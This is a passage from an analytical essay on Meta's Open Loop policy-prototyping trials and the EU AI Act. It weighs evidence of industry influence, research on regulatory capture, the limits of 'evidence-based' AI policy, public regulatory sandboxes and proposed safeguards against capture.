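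Meta defends the delay by arguing that the technical standards companies need in order to comply would not be ready in time, and that the governments of Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Poland and Czechia had also called for simpler AI rules. If the standards were late, the EU had a reason to postpone the deadline whether or not Meta asked for it.

Open Loop, in its claim about the AI Act, and its critics, in their claim about the Omnibus, both infer that a request worked because the requested change later appeared in an official text. Neither side properly accounts for requests that failed. Open Loop does not mention on its website that lawmakers left out co-providers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl do not weigh the demands that closely match the Omnibus against those the Commission ignored, such as Meta's request to delete the rules on general-purpose models.

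Lawmakers can also influence lobbyists. On October 13, 2023, Microsoft gave governments an "updated position" that favored regulating only the most capable AI models. Four days later, the public learned that negotiators were considering a separate tier for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. If so, Microsoft's paper resembled the negotiators' plan at least partly because Microsoft was following them, much as Open Loop followed Parliament on data quality.

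Better evidence would be a distinctive idea that appeared first in an Open Loop report and later in the law, or a negotiator's notes citing the trial. The most distinctive idea in the 2022 report was probably the co-provider, which lawmakers did not adopt.

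## Does testing rules with industry lead to capture or to better rules?

The main argument for policy prototyping is that mistakes are much easier to fix in a draft than in a law. Once a law takes effect, companies hire lawyers and redesign products to comply, and legislators may need years to amend it. Andrade and Zarra list human rights violations as well as high compliance and enforcement costs among the consequences of "bad policy". A rule against biased hiring software may fail to protect applicants if developers misunderstand what it requires. People who want strict AI laws therefore also have a reason to test them.

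The general case for co-regulation is that companies can spot problems that officials miss. The officials who drafted the AI Act's article on technical documentation knew what they meant, so they could hardly have discovered by rereading it that companies would be unsure how much detail to give. Wei and colleagues warn about capture but still value industry participation when it gives regulators technical expertise and a clearer view of the industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also favors drawing on industry expertise while protecting consumers.

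Small companies probably gain the most from being consulted, since few of them can afford a lobbyist in Brussels. Meta argued when it launched Open Loop that startups in particular needed a voice in debates about AI regulation. The AI Act trial gave them one, since 42 of its 53 companies had fewer than 50 employees.

Some participants have defended the method publicly. Fuelle (2023), in *Policy Prototyping & Regulatory Sandboxes*, wrote for Credo AI that testing policy is just as important as testing technology, and that taking part had helped the company "influence and shape the policy debate". The article ends by inviting readers to schedule a call about Credo AI's compliance software. Because it sold that software, Credo AI, unlike Meta, stood to gain from a demanding law.

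Evo said the first European trial had made it think about AI governance three to five years ahead, rather than its usual 12 months, and praised Facebook for "nudging the public agenda". Evo had a large stake in the subject because it processed data on more than 1.3 billion people. Facebook also chose to publish the statement in its launch post, where a complaint would have been out of place.

The government partners had better reasons to want an honest test. Singapore's regulators had a framework they wanted companies to use, so they needed to know whether companies could use it. Estonia and Malta would have to apply the AI Act. Their contributors included Estonia's chief data officer and the head of the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which suggests that both governments took the trial seriously, though it doesn't show that they agreed with every recommendation. After the Singapore trial,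 Open Loop advised policymakers to "realize the potential of policy experimentation", which is the kind of work Open Loop does.

Nobody has shown that a rule tested by Open Loop worked better in practice than a similar rule that went through an ordinary consultation.

### The capture argument

Critics and defenders of industry influence agree that officials know less about AI than companies do. This makes a company's trial informative, but it also makes it hard for officials to notice what the company left out. Suppose a company with a stake in a rule decides which parts to test and whom to ask. Officials with few other sources adopt its picture of the problem and write or enforce the rule accordingly. The public then gets less protection than it otherwise would have, even if nobody lied or took a bribe.

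Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, capture doesn't include a good rule that a company persuaded officials to adopt, or a bad rule that officials wrote without any help from industry.

In the classic theory of regulatory capture, established companies seek strict rules to keep out competitors. AI companies have accused each other of doing this. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations, and cite Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as one example.

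In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts for a study published that year. Most of the experts worked in American research or civil society, two were current or former congressional staffers, and four interviews were with people at European organizations. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewees saw a table of ways companies can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

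| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, panels and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research through money and jobs | 10 |
| Information management: withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status: policymakers' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
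| Media capture: influence over news coverage | 7 |

These counts show which channels worried experts, not how often companies use them or how well they work. Most interviewees worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. Most also believed that capture had not yet happened in the US. They disagreed about what the public interest was and proposed 14 different goals for regulation. The study covers industry influence on American policy in general, not Open Loop, but its categories are specific enough to apply to the program.

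Agenda-setting fits Open Loop best. One interviewee described companies hosting workshops to shape policymakers' views of which harms matter, and others mentioned companies promoting their preferred approach as the default. Open Loop's first European trial tested a procedure that Facebook had already proposed. A former congressional staffer added that companies like to argue about technical details because they know more about them than anyone else. A trial of whether Article 11 needs a template keeps the discussion on technical details and leaves little room for someone who thinks the law should ban more uses of AI.

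Open Loop partly fits the category of advocacy, because interviewees counted informational events and panels as advocacy and Open Loop opened its AI Act trial with one. It also partly fits information management, because Meta kept the participants' posts to itself. But both the full report and Open Loop's website state that most participants considered the tested provisions clear and feasible, which a company trying to weaken the law would have had reason to hide.

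The evidence for the other channels is weak or missing. Andrade and Zarra list 12 academics and think tank researchers among the program's partners and observers. Their names may lend the report credibility, but the list isn't evidence that Meta paid the researchers or changed their work. There is also no evidence that Open Loop influenced news coverage or relied on the status of Meta's executives.

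Birhane and colleagues cast a wider net in their 2026 paper. Seven experts met weekly for over ten months to discuss news reports, and combined what they found with earlier research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals. They arrived at 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political contributions
- conflicting involvement, such as officials moving to jobs in industry
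- market influence, such as using small companies to oppose a rule
- elusion of law, such as ignoring or misinterpreting existing rules
- influence on public debate and knowledge, such as funding research

They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles: 25 that the experts had collected and 75 Reuters stories from around the time of three AI summits and the final AI Act negotiations. They found 249 instances, mostly involving public debate or elusion of law.

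The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read and how they coded them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' own articles but only 3% of the Reuters stories. Two people coded each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanisms in common for 35. They settled their differences through discussion, a normal procedure that nonetheless makes the totals less objective than they look. Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

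Their definitions are more useful here than their totals. One mechanism, "direct involvement in rule-making", means helping to develop law or policy without a clear legal mandate. Open Loop does this when it drafts a prototype law. But the definition covers any organization, so a human rights group that drafted an amendment could also meet it, and meeting it doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

A large company can also try to influence regulation by organizing small companies to oppose a policy. Meta did organize small companies, but in 2022 they mostly approved of the provisions it showed them. The 2025 workshops were closer to this tactic, since Open Loop asked participants what was wrong with EU digital law and then published a call for reform.

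Birhane and colleagues also list narratives that companies use to justify capture, including that regulation stifles innovation and that rules are unclear or fragmented. One of their examples is Meta's 2024 complaint that local rules made it harder for its AI to understand regional languages and cultures. Open Loop's 2025 "Regulatory Iceberg", with its conflicting laws and fragmented institutions, fits the same pattern. But some rules really are unclear, so a complaint about them can serve a company's interests and still be correct. A trial is one of the few ways to find out whether it is.

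### What "evidence-based" leaves out

Open Loop promises lawmakers "evidence-based" recommendations, but its trials mainly produce evidence about what a rule requires of companies. Andrade and Zarra set out to test whether the AI Act would achieve its goals, and then asked companies whether its provisions were clear and whether they could comply. Lawmakers can learn a good deal from the answers about the burden of the law, but very little about the harm it would prevent. The trial did not include people such as hospital patients or rejected job applicants, who could have described that harm.

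The companies weren't well placed to fill the gap. When asked about risks, they focused more on causes, such as biased data, than on effects on people, such as discrimination. Andrade and Zarra noticed this themselves and recommended more guidance on it.

A trial could measure protection more directly by giving two groups of companies the same AI system with known faults, having one group follow the draft rule, and counting how many faults each group found. The first European trial came closest to this by collecting answers before and after the playbook, but it had no separate comparison group, and nobody checked whether the answers were right.

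Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, explain why such gaps matter. They argue that some harms are easier to measure than others, that companies disclose information selectively, and that unprecedented harms have no record to study. A government that insists on strong evidence before acting will therefore neglect certain risks. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited this for decades by calling for more research. The argument is about AI policy in general, not Open Loop. It doesn't fit the 2022 trial very well, because Andrade and Zarra suggested improvements to the AI Act and did not ask the EU to wait for better evidence.

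Casper and colleagues also criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) for failing to disclose conflicts of interest. Five of its 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not mention, and one of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them. Open Loop does better on disclosure because its reports identify Meta as the program's backer.

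Casper and colleagues argue that governments can get more evidence by regulating. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule such as a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules such as duties to assess risks or report incidents, because these produce the missing information. In February 2025, they found that the EU had nine of 15 such measures in full and five in part, while the US had only one in full. If they are right, delaying the AI Act also delays evidence about whether it is needed.

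In reply to the objection that process rules burden companies, Casper and colleagues argue that the burden is usually light, and Open Loop's results partly support them. Companies in the first trial expected an impact assessment to take a manageable amount of work, and most participants in the AI Act trial said they would assess risks even if their system was not high-risk. These were estimates and intentions, mostly from small companies, whereas Casper and colleagues are concerned with the developers of the most advanced models. Still, Open Loop, which Meta runs, produced some of the better evidence that companies could handle a duty to assess risks.

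Some supporters of evidence-based policy don't demand proof of harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* counts predictions and historical experience as evidence, alongside observed harms. This broader definition answers much of Casper and colleagues' objections, but it makes a trial like Open Loop's a smaller part of the evidence a legislator needs.

How an expert uses evidence also matters. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to American regulators, borrows the term "issue advocate" for someone who supports a particular policy and presents evidence that narrows the options. An honest broker sets out the alternatives and leaves the choice to others. Open Loop acted as an issue advocate in its first European trial, which tested only Facebook's approach. It came closer to being an honest broker when it showed companies both the Commission's and Parliament's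 wording on data quality. The same study describes information capture, in which companies gain control over regulators through the volume and complexity of what they submit. The AI Act trial doesn't fit that description, because its list of recommendations was short.

### Would a public sandbox be safer?

The AI Act requires every EU member state to have a regulatory sandbox. FARI, an AI institute in Brussels, explains that a public authority must set up the sandbox and supervise the companies that develop or test their AI systems there for a limited time, following an agreed plan. The authority also decides who gets in, and the law requires transparent and fair selection criteria. In Open Loop's trial, Meta's team invited most participants, moderated the discussion and wrote the report.

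Public control removes the most obvious conflict of interest. A company can still present its product in the best light, but it doesn't choose the other participants or write the official account of what happened. Unlike Meta, the authority also has legal duties to the public.

Secrecy remains a problem in public sandboxes. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, the authority writes a report when a company leaves the sandbox, but may publish it only if the company agrees. Authorities must also publish annual reports on their sandboxes, but these will probably contain less detail. Open Loop published charts and quotations from named participants, so outsiders may learn more from a Meta trial than from a particular company's time in a public sandbox. In April 2022, lawmakers had already argued in a committee draft for more transparency about how authorities used sandboxes, according to the European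 Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act and regulatory sandboxes*.

Officials who work closely with a company may also come to see its problems as their own. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Fernandes Da Silva Ranchordas and Vinci (2024) draw on Italy's early sandboxes to examine a tool they place "between collaboration and capture". Governments have their own reasons to be generous, since a successful sandbox can attract investment.

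There is little evidence that sandboxes serve the public, even after ten years of use in finance. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) finds that they seem to benefit the technology companies that take part. But the available studies don't show how sandboxes have affected regulation more broadly or whether the resulting products help anyone else, and the same evidence is missing for Open Loop.

Open Loop studied sandboxes as part of its AI Act program. In the summary of its April 2023 report, it called for clear goals, technical expertise and transparency. In the earlier report, Andrade and Zarra also asked for protection from enforcement. The final Act partly provides this by exempting companies from its administrative fines if they follow the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection makes companies more willing to reveal problems, but it also gives them an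 advantage over competitors outside the sandbox.

A sandbox mainly tests products, so a government that wants to know whether a draft law is workable would have to run its own prototype. It could use much of Open Loop's method, including the questions, and choose the participants itself.

### Proposed safeguards

Wei and colleagues want governments and civil society to build their own technical expertise so they depend less on what companies tell them. They also recommend independent funding, stricter ethics rules and more access for civil society, particularly before officials write a first draft. Most of their interviewees doubted that transparency alone would be enough. Birhane and colleagues call for declarations of conflicts of interest in rule-making, and cite the OECD's advice to involve diverse groups and use external control.

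The appliedAI Institute has made narrower proposals for AI sandboxes. It wants clear selection criteria that favor novel, legally uncertain and socially beneficial systems. It would also require a standard EU template for exit reports and admit only companies that agree to have key findings published. Most of these ideas would also work for a company-run trial.

| Safeguard | Proposed by | Does Open Loop meet it? |
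|---|---|---|
| Independent funding | Wei and colleagues | No. Meta pays for the program. |
| Early access for civil society | Wei and colleagues | Partly. Civil society groups observed the AI Act trial, but companies gave almost all the answers. |
| Declared conflicts of interest | Birhane and colleagues | Partly. Reports name Meta, but the UK report does not discuss its stake in the market. |
| External control | Birhane and colleagues | Partly. Some governments helped design trials, but their power over the final reports is unclear. |
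| Clear selection criteria | appliedAI Institute | Partly. The AI Act report gives two criteria, but most participants came by invitation. |
| Publication of key findings | appliedAI Institute | Mostly. Reports are public, but the full answers are not. |

Meta could fix several of these shortcomings with little effort. It could add to each report a paragraph on how the recommendations would affect its business, publish participants' answers with names removed, and let the partner government choose the participants. Patients, job applicants and others affected by AI could also answer questions alongside the companies, though recruiting them would take more work.

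Independent funding is harder to arrange because someone else would have to pay. Wei and colleagues also warn that wider participation can slow policymaking, and legislators already complain that AI develops faster than they can legislate. A ministry that cannot fund its own trial may have to choose between Meta's and none. It can reasonably accept Meta's if it treats the results as evidence from an interested party and consults the people the rule is meant to protect before changing the text.
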